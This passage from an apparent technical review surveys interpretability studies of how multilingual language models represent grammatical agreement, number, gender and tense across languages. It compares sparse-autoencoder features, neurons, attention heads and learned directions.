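The distinction between input and output features may help explain the uneven results for grammar. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of Gemma tend to score low on both input and output, and Brinkmann and colleagues took their features from layer 16 of 32. But the output score is probably a poor test of a shared plural feature, which might promote *are* in English, *sont* in French and *sind* in German. A single list of words would not capture this effect, and an English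 prompt would show only part of it.

A direction can have the same role in several languages even if it is a poor way to control the text, so none of this is evidence against shared features.

### Forced and ordinary activity

A successful clamp shows that the feature is enough to change the output under the experiment's conditions. Llama-3-8B can write a past-tense translation of a present-tense sentence when the "past" feature is forced high enough, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that feature when it translates an ordinary past-tense sentence. The clamped strengths were usually outside the natural range, and in the example with four features, a single feature at its normal strength would have little influence.

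Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, came closer to ordinary use, though only for English. They removed plural features from the subject noun in prompts such as "the men in the park", and Pythia-70M then produced singular verbs. The reverse intervention produced plural verbs. This does test agreement, because changing the noun's features affected the verb. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, some features that were active on plural nouns did not influence the verb, which is another reason not to treat every plural feature as part of agreement.

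The corresponding singular features were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia represents number as the presence or absence of plural, with no equally important marker for singular. If larger multilingual models do the same, forcing a "singular" feature on would be a poor way to make a translation singular in any language, and its failure in French or Turkish would not be evidence that the model represents number separately in each language.

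## Agreement tested without a dictionary

An SAE's dictionary only approximates the model's activity, so it could make languages look more alike, or less alike, than they are. Studies that alter neurons, attention heads or learned directions instead of SAE features provide an independent check. Most find that languages share part of what a model uses for agreement, and that similar languages share more than distant ones.

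### Agreement neurons

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, changed one neuron at a time and measured the effect on the verb. Their multilingual models were m-BERT and XGLM, which predicts the next token as current chatbots do. For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", they computed

y = p(*observe*) / p(*observes*)

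which is below 1 if the model prefers the right form. They then gave a single neuron the activation it has on "The doctors near the cars" and computed y again. If y rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.15/0.10 − 1 = 0.5. Unlike a strongly clamped feature, the neuron always takes a value that the model itself produces on an ordinary sentence.

For each language and sentence type, Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest effects and compared the English list with those for French, German and Dutch. The overlap was significantly above chance for every sentence type in XGLM, but mostly not in m-BERT. Even a small overlap exceeds chance, since two random sets of 30 from m-BERT's 9,984 neurons share any neurons less than 9% of the time. Even in XGLM, the overlap between two languages was much smaller than the overlap between two sentence types within one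 language, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons are language-specific.

The m-BERT result contrasts with that of Stańczak and colleagues, who found significant overlap for number in 40% of language pairs in the same model. They chose neurons useful to a probe, whereas Mueller and colleagues chose those that affected the verb. The model may therefore encode number in similar places across languages without using the same neurons to choose a verb form.

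Vocabulary also affects the neuron lists. When Mueller and colleagues replaced words like *managers* and *observe* with shorter ones like *cats* and *see*, the top neurons for the same English sentence type changed more than one would expect if those neurons handled only agreement.

### One attention head in English and Spanish

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced how Gemma 2B carries number from the subject to the verb. They ran the model on a sentence with a plural subject, replaced one component's output with its output on the singular version, and measured how far the prediction moved towards a singular verb. In both English and Spanish, the most influential attention head at the last token before the verb was head 7 in layer 13.

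This head's outputs for singular and plural subjects differ mainly along one direction. Neurons in later MLPs read that direction and promote verb forms that agree with the subject. One of these neurons promotes *are* and *were* when its activation is positive, and *is* and *was* when it is negative.

The same head could still write number along different directions in the two languages. To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the English direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it after plural subjects had the opposite effect. In one example, the forms of "to be" among the top predictions changed from *era*, *es* and *fue* to *son* and *eran*, while most of the other top predictions stayed. They chose the steering strength on separate validation sentences, so the added signal may have been stronger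 than the head's normal one.

They found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction flipped the model's preference between Spanish verb forms after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones.

The last steps differ more between English and Spanish. The MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 2B matters more for Spanish, and one of its neurons promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, including French *ont* and Italian *abbiano*. So Gemma seems to use the same number signal across languages but turn it into words partly through different mechanisms. Ferrando and Costa-jussà warn that results from two languages can't establish a general rule, especially for more distant languages.

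### Learning which direction to swap

Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the direction along which the head's outputs varied most, but later layers may not use that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction based on its effect on the model's output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method because a concept may not have its own neurons.

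DAS runs the model on two inputs, a base such as "The man near the cabinet" and a source such as "The men near the cabinet". It then changes one vector in the base run:

x′ = x_base + (a · x_source − a · x_base) a

where

- x_base and x_source are the vectors at the same layer and position in the two runs;
- a is the learned direction, with length one;
- a · x_source and a · x_base are the amounts of each vector that lie along a;
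- x′ is the vector that the rest of the model receives.

Suppose a is (0.6, 0.8), the base vector is (1, 2) and the source vector is (5, 4). The base has 2.2 along a and the source has 6.2, so x′ is (1, 2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 5.2). This vector matches the source along a and the base at right angles to a. Training adjusts a until this swap makes the model predict *are* instead of *is*. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

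In a demonstration by Geiger and colleagues, a network with two hidden neurons computes whether two inputs are both true. Swapping one neuron's value between runs sometimes gives the wrong answer, as if the network didn't represent the two inputs separately. If the hidden vector is first rotated by 20 degrees, swapping one coordinate gives the right answer every time.

On Pythia-1B, *CausalGym* found that DAS had an average effect of 10.7 in log-odds, compared with 3.7 for the direction of a linear probe. After a correction for success on arbitrary labels, DAS scored 3.3 and the probe 4.2. A direction's success in the language used to train it is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it would be much stronger evidence if the same direction also worked in a second language without retraining.

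### Swapping number and gender across languages

This cross-language test is the basis of *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues. They studied two models built to be multilingual, mGPT and Tiny Aya, and two sizes of Llama 3.2, in 15 languages overall. For each language, they trained a separate direction at every layer and three positions in the sentence, then applied it to 100 new sentence pairs in each of the other languages.

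The number test covered 12 languages and asked for a verb after sentences like "The man near the cabinet". The gender test covered 13 and asked for a pronoun after sentences like "Mary lied because". (A third test, on questions such as "I know what she saw", covered seven.)

The number test covers 12 languages, all Indo-European, so it provides no evidence about Turkish or Arabic. Arabic would be an interesting addition because it has a dual, a separate form for two of something, which Boguraev and colleagues suggest could disrupt the swap. The gender test includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but like Brinkmann and colleagues' translation tests, it covers only the gender of people.

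The number test is stricter than many of the steering experiments in one respect, because the direction has to encode the number of the subject. "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" end in the same singular noun, so a swap at *cabinet* can change the verb only if the vector there already contains information about *man* or *men*.

Boguraev and colleagues compared the transfer with several controls:

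- They measured whether the swap also shifted the model between unrelated words such as *dog* and *give*.
- They used directions learned for one construction on another, such as number directions on the pronoun test.
- They replaced *is* and *are* with *has* and *have*, which a direction for number should also affect.

In all four models and at every position, transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect on unrelated words or other constructions. Number directions also transferred to *has* and *have*, and to their counterparts in other languages. This makes it unlikely that DAS had learned only a link between translations of *is* and *are*.

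The p-values are extremely small, often below one in a trillion, but they don't measure how large the transfer was. They may also overstate the certainty, because the 132 ordered pairs of the twelve languages aren't independent. Each language appears in 22 of them.

The controls leave one gap because the unrelated-word test used directions trained on real verb forms. A stricter test would train an English direction to switch between *dog* and *give* when the subject changes from *man* to *men*, then check whether the same direction also switches between *perro* and *dar* in Spanish. If it does, some of the transfer would come from a general similarity between translated sentences.

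### Reading the distance coefficient

To find out what makes transfer stronger or weaker, Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression with typological distance as a predictor. Typological distance measures how different two languages are in grammatical properties such as word order. Greater distance went with weaker transfer in every case:

| Test | Position of the swap | Coefficient for distance |
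|---|---|---|
| Number | Subject (*the man*) | −0.577 |
| Number | Preposition (*near*) | −0.558 |
| Number | Second noun (*the cabinet*) | −0.432 |
| Gender | Name (*Mary*) | −0.462 |
| Gender | Verb (*lied*) | −0.320 |
| Gender | *because* | −0.498 |

The coefficient of −0.577 isn't a correlation or a percentage. The outcome is a log odds-ratio, which *CausalGym* defines as

log [ (p(*is*) / p(*are*) before the swap) × (p(*are*) / p(*is*) after the swap) ]

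Boguraev and colleagues used the highest log odds-ratio across the layers. They also rescaled distance so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation among the language pairs. The coefficient means that, for a model of average size, the predicted log odds-ratio is 0.577 lower when a language pair is one standard deviation further apart. With natural logarithms, this multiplies the odds-ratio by about 0.56.

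Suppose the model prefers *is* by 10 to 1 before the swap and *are* by 5 to 1 afterwards, an odds ratio of 50. For a pair one standard deviation further apart, the predicted ratio is 28, so the model would prefer *are* by only 2.8 to 1. At three standard deviations, the predicted ratio falls to about 9, and the model would still slightly prefer *is*.

How serious the loss is depends on the average strength of transfer, which appears only in charts. Boguraev and colleagues don't say whether the regression included cases in which a direction was tested in its own training language. Those cases have a distance of zero and usually the strongest effects, so including them would make the slope steeper even if all the other languages received the same amount of transfer.

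Typological distance is probably also a proxy for shared tokens and related words, which languages with similar grammar tend to have. All these measures of similarity correlate in the study, so its data can't separate their effects.

The effect of training text is harder to judge. For number in mGPT, the amount of text in a language correlated only weakly with how well its direction worked in other languages (0.18) and how well their directions worked in it (0.25). The paper concludes that training text matters little, and that transfer is concentrated in languages whose grammar is close to that of many others in the sample. For gender, however, the same correlations were 0.63 and 0.77, too strong to dismiss even with only 13 languages.

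Model size had no significant effect on the overall strength of transfer. This fits poorly with Stańczak and colleagues' conclusion that bigger models share less across languages.

### Attention heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, by Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, extends the search for shared attention heads to many more languages. It covers six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the forms tested. Four of these (Turkish, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian) are not Indo-European. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish verbs don't change with the subject, and English verbs change only in the third person singular.

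The prompts resemble a grammar exercise: "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". For each head, Gidi and colleagues ran a prompt with a different pronoun, such as *I*, and replaced the head's output with its output from the *he* prompt. They measured the result in two ways:

target-logit recovery = L_patched(*speaks*) − L_I(*speaks*)

minimal-pair recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_I) / (Δ_he − Δ_I)

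where

- L is a logit, the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities;
- Δ is the logit of *speaks* minus the logit of *speak*;
- the subscripts *I* and *he* refer to ordinary runs with those pronouns, and "patched" to the *I* run with one head replaced.

Suppose Δ, the logit of *speaks* minus the logit of *speak*, is −4 with *I* and 4 with *he*. If replacing a head raises the logit of *speaks* by 2 and doesn't change the logit of *speak*, target-logit recovery is 2 and minimal-pair recovery is 2/8, or 0.25. If it raises both logits by 2, target-logit recovery is still 2, but minimal-pair recovery is zero. Only minimal-pair recovery isolates the choice between verb forms, but it can't be used for Swedish, where the verb has the same form with both pronouns.

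Each language then has a list of scores, one for every head in the model. Gidi and colleagues dropped the signs and computed the correlation between the lists of two languages in the same model. Using minimal-pair recovery, the average among languages with changing verbs was 0.588. The table gives the averages for each change of pronoun:

| Pronouns | From first to second | From second to first |
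|---|---|---|
| *I* and *you* (singular) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| *I* and *he* | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| *we* and *they* | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| *he* and *they* | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Only *he* and *they* isolate number; the other pairs test person. None of them tests gender or tense.

Correlation gives most weight to extreme values, so two languages that depend heavily on the same two or three heads can score high even if they differ everywhere else. A correlation of 0.588 therefore doesn't mean that languages share 59% of their heads. Because the comparison ignores signs, a head can also count as similar even if it promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another. The individual scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

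With target-logit recovery, the similarity among languages whose verbs change was lower and more variable. It was lower still between these languages and those whose verbs do not change.

English is a useful comparison because its verbs change form with some subjects but not others. In all six models, the important English heads resembled those of the other languages with agreement more closely when the contrast involved *he*, as in *speak* and *speaks*, than when both forms were *speak*. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models reuse heads when languages require the same grammatical operation.

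Part of the English result could be an artifact of the measurement. If both pronouns take *speak*, replacing a head may hardly change the logit, so the scores would be mostly noise and correlate poorly with anything. Swedish and Chinese might look dissimilar for the same reason.

Gidi and colleagues also checked whether shared heads behave alike by measuring how much of each head's attention went to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else. For heads in the top 20 of both languages, the average similarity of these profiles was about 0.93. This is weaker evidence of similar behavior than it seems, because a profile has only three numbers and "everything else" usually dominates. In languages with changing verbs, the average profile is 0.288 for the pronoun, 0.023 for the infinitive and 0.689 for the rest. In languages without such changes, it is 0.177, 0.061 and 0.762. These two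 averages are meant to illustrate a difference, but their cosine similarity is 0.98.

The results across training are easier to compare with the dictionary evidence. In BLOOM-1B7, the similarity of the important heads tended to rise between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. Using a crosscoder, Bayazit and colleagues also found more overlap late in BLOOM's training, so the increase they saw doesn't seem to be a product of their method.

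### Units that react to agreement errors

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied individual entries of the residual stream, which they call units. For each type of error, they compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions and kept the 1% of units whose activity on the last token differed most. They tested seven models, mainly on a set of 67 English grammatical phenomena.

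They then removed these units and measured how often the models still preferred the grammatical sentence. The figures are average losses of accuracy in percentage points over all 67 phenomena, not just agreement:

| Intervention | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Set 1% of units to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

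The chosen units matter more than random ones in every row, but the margin is small in the last two. The size of the drop also varies widely between models. With 1% of the units set to zero, Gemma lost 20.9 points and DeepSeek only 0.8.

In English, subject-verb agreement, agreement between determiners and nouns (*this book*, *these books*) and agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another. They shared 6% to 8% with phenomena other than agreement. But when Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested grammatical sentences with an out-of-place noun or verb, the units for those sentences overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. Some of the overlap between types of agreement may therefore be a general response to an unexpected word.

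In Gemma, English and Russian agreement shared 10% of their units on average, and English and Chinese shared 2.2%; overlap by chance would be 1%. The Chinese figure partly reflects a different task. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese sentences tested pronouns and classifiers, which are words that go between a number and a noun and have to suit that noun.

A broader comparison kept the task constant by using MultiBLiMP's items for subject-verb number agreement. Across all 90 languages, overlap ranged from none, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap rose with grammatical similarity. This extends the pattern in Boguraev and colleagues' results to many more languages, though words shared by related languages could also raise the overlap.

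The cross-language part doesn't include ablations, so it doesn't show that removing the units found in Czech would harm agreement in Serbo-Croatian. A unit that reacts to errors also needn't represent singular or plural, since it could respond to any wrong verb ending, whatever the subject's number.

### Comparing heads, directions and features

Both kinds of evidence favour a mixture of shared and language-specific features. Brinkmann and colleagues' feature lists overlapped only in part, though several features were common to nearly all the languages. The studies without dictionaries also found significant but incomplete sharing. Two of them linked the extent of sharing to grammatical similarity, which fits the smaller overlap for Hindi and Arabic in BLOOM.

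If a single feature contained all the number information in every language, a direction learned in English should work equally well in Dutch and Farsi. Boguraev and colleagues' distance effect is evidence against this. It doesn't rule out a universal feature, however, because that feature could be one part of each language's representation. Suppose the number directions are

- English: 0.8u + 0.6w
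- Dutch: 0.8u + 0.48w + 0.36t
- Farsi: 0.8u + 0.6z

where u, w, t and z each have length one and are at right angles to one another. All three languages share u, but Dutch also shares w with English. If singular and plural differ in each language only along its own direction, a swap along the English direction produces 86% of the normal change in Dutch and 41% in Farsi. A dictionary with a feature for u could correctly show it in all three languages, while DAS would correctly show that transfer depends on similarity.

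The studies also test different kinds of sharing. Gidi and colleagues show that an attention head at the same place in the model matters in two languages, but the head could write number along one direction in Finnish and another in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's steering experiment makes separate directions unlikely for English and Spanish in Gemma, but the 29-language comparison has no equivalent test.

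Conversely, the same direction could carry number in two languages even if different heads write it. DAS would then show successful transfer, while a comparison of heads would show little overlap. A direction found by DAS also need not match a single dictionary feature. It could combine features for plural nouns, *they* and clause boundaries, as long as the combination changes the verb. A shared dictionary feature may respond to plural nouns in both languages without affecting the verb in either.

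Lists of components can also differ for reasons unrelated to language. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement from five models, using sentences with rarer or more common words. The circuits differed in structure but kept, on average, 90% to 94% of the models' accuracy. They overlapped about as much across word frequencies as across repeated samples at the same frequency. Comparisons of heads across languages therefore need the same baseline as the dictionary counts, which is the overlap between two samples of one language.

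The dictionary and DAS results come from different models, so their directions aren't directly comparable. A researcher could compare them by training DAS directions for number at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where Brinkmann and colleagues found plural feature 31536. If that feature accounts for most of the transfer between languages, removing its direction from the DAS directions should eliminate most of that transfer. If transfer remains strong, the languages must share information about number that this feature doesn't contain.

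## Searches for features confined to one language

Some researchers compare languages to find features that set one apart from the rest. Studies of overlap instead start with a grammatical value, such as plural, and count the features that languages share for it. Language-specific features are easy to find, but most seem to track which language the text is in. Only one of the studies below, on the English past tense, tested a grammatical category directly.

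### Scoring by strength and by frequency

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used public dictionaries for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran translations of the same 100 sentences in ten languages through each model and gave every feature a monolinguality score for each language:

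ν = μ − γ

where

- μ is the feature's average strength on text in that language;
- γ is the mean of its average strengths in the other nine languages.

A feature with an average strength of 10 in French and zero in every other language scores 10 for French. A feature averaging 40 in French, 36 in Spanish and zero in the other eight languages scores 40 − 36/9 = 36, so it ranks higher as a "French" feature even though it is nearly as strong in Spanish. This happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the feature with the second-highest score for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

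In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie and colleagues measured how often a feature is active, whatever its strength. They used dictionaries for the MLP outputs in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, about two million features in total. For each feature, they computed the share of tokens that activate it in each of 15 languages, rescaled these shares to add up to one, and took the entropy:

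H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

where qₖ is the rescaled share for language k. H is zero for a feature that is active in one language only, and ln 15, or 2.71, for one that is equally common in all 15.

For example, with only four languages, a feature might be active on 30% of Russian tokens, 6% of Bulgarian tokens and 2% each of Hindi and English tokens. Rescaled to sum to 1, these shares are 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which give an entropy of 0.80. An even spread over the four languages would give 1.39.

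Andrylie and colleagues selected features by how often they were active, not by low entropy. They kept a feature if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and called it language-specific if no other language reached half its highest activation rate. The feature in the example would still count as Russian-specific if it were active on 14% of Bulgarian tokens, but at 16% it would count as shared. One of their English-specific features, which responds to the structure of formal writing, has an entropy of 1.90, about the same as a feature equally common in six or seven languages.

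A feature that is active only on past-tense verbs fails the 98% requirement if more than 2% of the sentences have no such verb. The search therefore excludes features for most individual grammatical values, whether or not languages share them, and favours features that are active throughout a language's text.

Measuring a feature by its average strength can also assign it to a different language than measuring it by frequency. If a feature is active on 40% of Turkish tokens at strength 1 and on 5% of Spanish tokens at strength 10, it is far more frequent in Turkish, but its average strength over all tokens is 0.4 in Turkish and 0.5 in Spanish. Andrylie and colleagues found a similar case in layer 10, where feature 97688 met their criteria for Turkish but activated most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages.

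### Endings among the 540 features

The search found 540 language-specific features, mostly in the middle and late layers. Another 503 features passed the same filters but were common in two or more languages. Those shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

To label the language-specific features, Andrylie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the 40 passages that activated each one most. Many of the resulting descriptions concern inflection:

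- In Russian, features in layers 7 to 12 respond to stems and suffixes and to markers of case, tense and aspect.
- In Bulgarian, features in the first two layers respond to common suffixes, including some for gender and number.
- In Hindi, features in the first five layers respond to postpositions, parts of auxiliary verbs and the vowel signs used in inflection. Later ones respond to particular verb conjugations.

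A language model then used each description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. It was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But this is a poor test of the grammatical details in the descriptions. Half of the passages didn't activate the feature, and for a feature that is active in 98% of Russian examples, most of those passages must have been in other languages. The description "Russian text" could therefore have scored well without mentioning case or tense.

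The tokens that a feature promotes give more specific evidence. Andrylie and colleagues estimated these by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. Three of the late Russian features promote recognisable endings:

| Feature | Layer | Some of the endings promoted | Grammatical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68491 | 13 | *-akh*, *-nykh*, *-ovykh* | Plural, in certain cases |
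| 56964 | 15 | *-leniem*, *-stvennogo*, *-stvennykh* | Singular and plural, in several cases |
| 119968 | 15 | *-at'*, *-ayte*, *-ayu* | Infinitive, imperative, first person singular |

Only feature 68491 has Russian endings that are all of one grammatical number, the plural. But these endings also all end in the same Cyrillic letter, and the feature's list includes *kh* in Latin script, so it may represent a spelling pattern. The other two features mix several grammatical values, so they look more like general features for building Russian words than features for singular or past.

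The number of language-specific features doesn't follow the amount of inflection either. The published lists contain 37 features for Vietnamese, whose words don't inflect, and only five for Spanish, whose verbs have dozens of forms.

### What suppressing the features does

Andrylie and colleagues measured the effect of these features on perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds roughly to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To suppress a language's features, they subtracted a fixed fraction of each feature's peak strength at every token, across all layers. With a fraction of 0.1, the results for five of the languages were as follows:

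| Features suppressed | Perplexity in that language, before | After | Increase | Largest increase in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 20.8 | 21.8 | 5% | Bulgarian, 7% |
| Bulgarian | 21.4 | 41.4 | 94% | Italian, 7% |
| Hindi | 9.9 | 30.7 | 210% | Bulgarian, 65% |
| Spanish | 25.2 | 43.7 | 73% | Portuguese, 24% |
| Portuguese | 28.3 | 512.3 | 1,709% | Bulgarian, 22% |

Suppressing a language's features usually does the most damage in that language, and the damage is very large for Portuguese. Russian is an exception, since suppressing its 26 features harmed Bulgarian slightly more than Russian. Suppressing the Hindi features also affected other languages considerably. Part of this may come from the method, which subtracts the same amount even from tokens where a feature was off, which pushes the vector in a direction that ordinary text may never produce.

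Deng and colleagues used a cleaner intervention that removes the part of the vector that lies along the feature's direction. They removed the top two features for each language and measured the model's loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The loss rose much more in the target language than in the others. Removing the French features had almost no effect on Japanese but a clear effect on Spanish in some layers, as one would expect from a feature that ranks highly for both French and Spanish. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the two separate removals combined, which suggests that the features are partly redundant.

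These results are good evidence that the model uses the features, but they don't show what it uses them for. Perplexity and loss are measured over every token, so they rise whether the model predicts the wrong ending, the wrong word or the wrong language.

An experiment with mixed-language sentences suggests that features confined to one language track the language itself. When Deng and colleagues put Spanish words before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish features became more active on that noun, and the features for the noun's own language became less active. A feature that tracks the surrounding language would help a model choose any Spanish word, singular or plural.

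Minimal pairs could show whether a feature only marks the language or also contributes to agreement. *Fue* and *fui* are both Spanish, so removing a feature that only marks the language should make both less likely and leave the preference between them about the same. If removing the feature made the model choose the wrong person or number, the feature would have some part in agreement.

### Shared middle layers and separate late ones

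In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) followed features from layer to layer using cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE. A cross-layer transcoder computes features from the input to each MLP and uses them to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones, so researchers can trace how an early feature influences a late one.

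Harrasse and colleagues trained their main models, which were small (12 layers and about 178 million parameters), on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model. They also trained one model without English. For every mixture, an entropy score like the one above showed that features were relatively language-specific in the early layers, widely shared in the middle and more language-specific again near the end. In the model without English, sharing peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore don't require a dominant language. However, a four-layer model did not show the pattern.

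In the late layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Replacing one language's late features with another's made the corresponding word in the new language rank much higher, though moving it to first place usually took further changes. These features seem to help turn a shared representation into words of a particular language.

Andrylie and colleagues counted different features from Harrasse and colleagues, which may explain why their findings on early layers look inconsistent. Andrylie and colleagues found the most widely shared features in the early and middle layers, but they kept only features that are active in nearly every example of some language. Harrasse and colleagues also counted rarer features. In the early layers, many of these respond to single tokens, and most tokens belong mainly to one language.

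This work comes closest to discussing grammatical agreement in a remark that circuits for determiners, such as *the* and *le*, remain largely language-specific. Determiners carry number and gender in French and German, so this could be important. But the expected next words in the example prompts, *It was a piece* and *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), are *of* and *de*, which don't agree with anything.

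### The past tense in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, tested a grammatical contrast using attention heads and MLPs instead of dictionary features. They gave Qwen2-0.5B prompts using 62 verbs, such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be *walked*. The Chinese versions used the same verb form in both sentences.

They identified two groups of heads by the words they promoted. Copy heads promoted the verb from the prompt in its various forms, along with related words. Past-tense heads promoted words like *was* and *were*. Zhang and colleagues then removed each group, and separately the MLPs in the last four layers:

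| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy heads | Past forms fall by 142 places on average, present forms by 221 | Verbs fall by 202 places |
| Past-tense heads | Past forms barely move, present forms rise by 83 places | Correct verbs rise by 5 places |
| Late MLPs | Past form beats present form in 47% of cases, down from 97% | Correct verb ranks first in 24% of cases, down from 25% |

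The two languages therefore share the components that retrieve the verb, while English needs others to put it in the past tense. The result is especially clear for the late MLPs, because removing them lowers English accuracy to about the level of guessing. If their removal had damaged the model in general, Chinese accuracy should have fallen too. However, the Chinese baseline is low, because the intact model ranked the correct verb first only a quarter of the time.

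The past-tense heads may also be less specific to English than they appear. The words they promoted included Chinese verbs followed by *le*, a marker of completed action. The Chinese test sentences left out *le*, so completing them did not require a component that promotes it. If the expected answers included *le*, the same heads might matter in both languages, which would suggest a shared representation of something like "completed or past".

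### Four reasons for a language-specific feature

Features or components can differ between languages for at least four reasons, with different implications for whether the languages share a grammatical value.

A feature may be confined to one language because other languages lack the category. The past-tense components in Qwen2-0.5B are the best example, since Chinese verbs have no past ending for the late MLPs to produce. A French feature for feminine nouns with no counterpart in Turkish would be another. Such features are not evidence against sharing among languages that do have the category. A language can also mark a category only in part, as in English, where verbs change with some subjects and not others.

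Two languages may have the same grammatical category but apply different rules to it, as Hindi and French do for gender agreement. BLOOM's Hindi features for aspect may reflect such a rule, and the model could still have a "feminine" feature shared across languages.

Noun class is an extreme example, because speakers have to learn it word by word. In French, *soleil* ("sun") is masculine and *lune* ("moon") is feminine, while in German *Sonne* is feminine and *Mond* is masculine. If a model's middle layers represent the sun identically in both languages, that representation alone can't determine the article. The model also has to represent which language it is writing or retain information about the particular word.

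French and German must therefore assign nouns to classes differently, but "feminine" could still be a shared value. A shared feature for feminine class would be active on *lune* and *Sonne* and inactive on *soleil* and *Mond*. A feature based on meaning would group *soleil* with *Sonne*. None of these searches made this comparison, and the 98% filter would reject any feature that stored the class of a single noun.

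Languages may also share a representation of a grammatical value, such as plural, but produce its endings with separate late features. Russian feature 68491 would be an example if it represents plural endings rather than their spelling. The evidence from Gemma 2B is better, because the English direction for number also worked in Spanish, while a late neuron promoted plural verbs in several languages other than English. A search limited to the last layers would find mostly differences between languages, even if an earlier layer represented the plural the same way in all of them.

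Finally, the separation may come from differences in script or tokenization that have nothing to do with number or gender. Russian feature 121507 in Llama 3.2 1B responds to pieces of Cyrillic text. It was active in a German sentence that gave a Russian chess player's name in both alphabets, and it contributed to a language classifier built from these features labeling the sentence as Russian. Harrasse and colleagues found that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often breaks Arabic words into small fragments, which the model's first few layers then put back together.

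People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so it would be useful for testing whether a feature responds to grammar or to script. A feature for Serbian plural endings should be active in both versions of a sentence, while a feature for Cyrillic text should be active only in the Cyrillic one. The tokenizer would split the two versions differently, so a plural feature that was active in both would be fairly convincing evidence that it doesn't depend on script or particular tokens.

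### How one feature can count as both

The searches and the overlap counts use different definitions, so their results need not conflict:

| Study | Part of the model | When a feature counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Residual stream, halfway up | Shared if it is among the top 32 for a grammatical value in at least two languages |
| Deng and colleagues | Residual stream, layer by layer | Language-specific if its average strength is much higher in one language |
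| Andrylie and colleagues | MLP outputs, all layers | Language-specific if it is very common in one language and less than half as common in any other |

A feature that is active on 30% of Russian tokens and 14% of Bulgarian ones would be Russian-specific by the frequency criterion. It would also count as shared under Brinkmann and colleagues' method if it contributed strongly to the probes for plural in both languages.

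Other features appear in only one kind of study. Brinkmann and colleagues' past-tense feature would probably fail the 98% filter in any language. A feature active on nearly all Russian text would pass the filter easily but may contribute little to a probe that separates singular from plural within Russian. The totals of 540 language-specific and 503 shared features therefore don't measure how much of a model's grammar is shared.

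A feature that is active in only one language also may not control the output language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied the residual stream at the end of one translation prompt into another in Gemma 3 4B, one layer at a time. Copies from layers 15 and 16 could switch the output to English, whatever sentence they came from. Information about the sentence began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English settled around layer 24.

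The switch to English behaved like a single direction, but no set of dictionary features reproduced it. Later on, dictionary features distinguished related target languages, but changing them at the last token of the prompt didn't change the model's output language. A search based on activity can therefore miss a signal that controls the output language, and can also find features that have no control over it, at least at the position tested.

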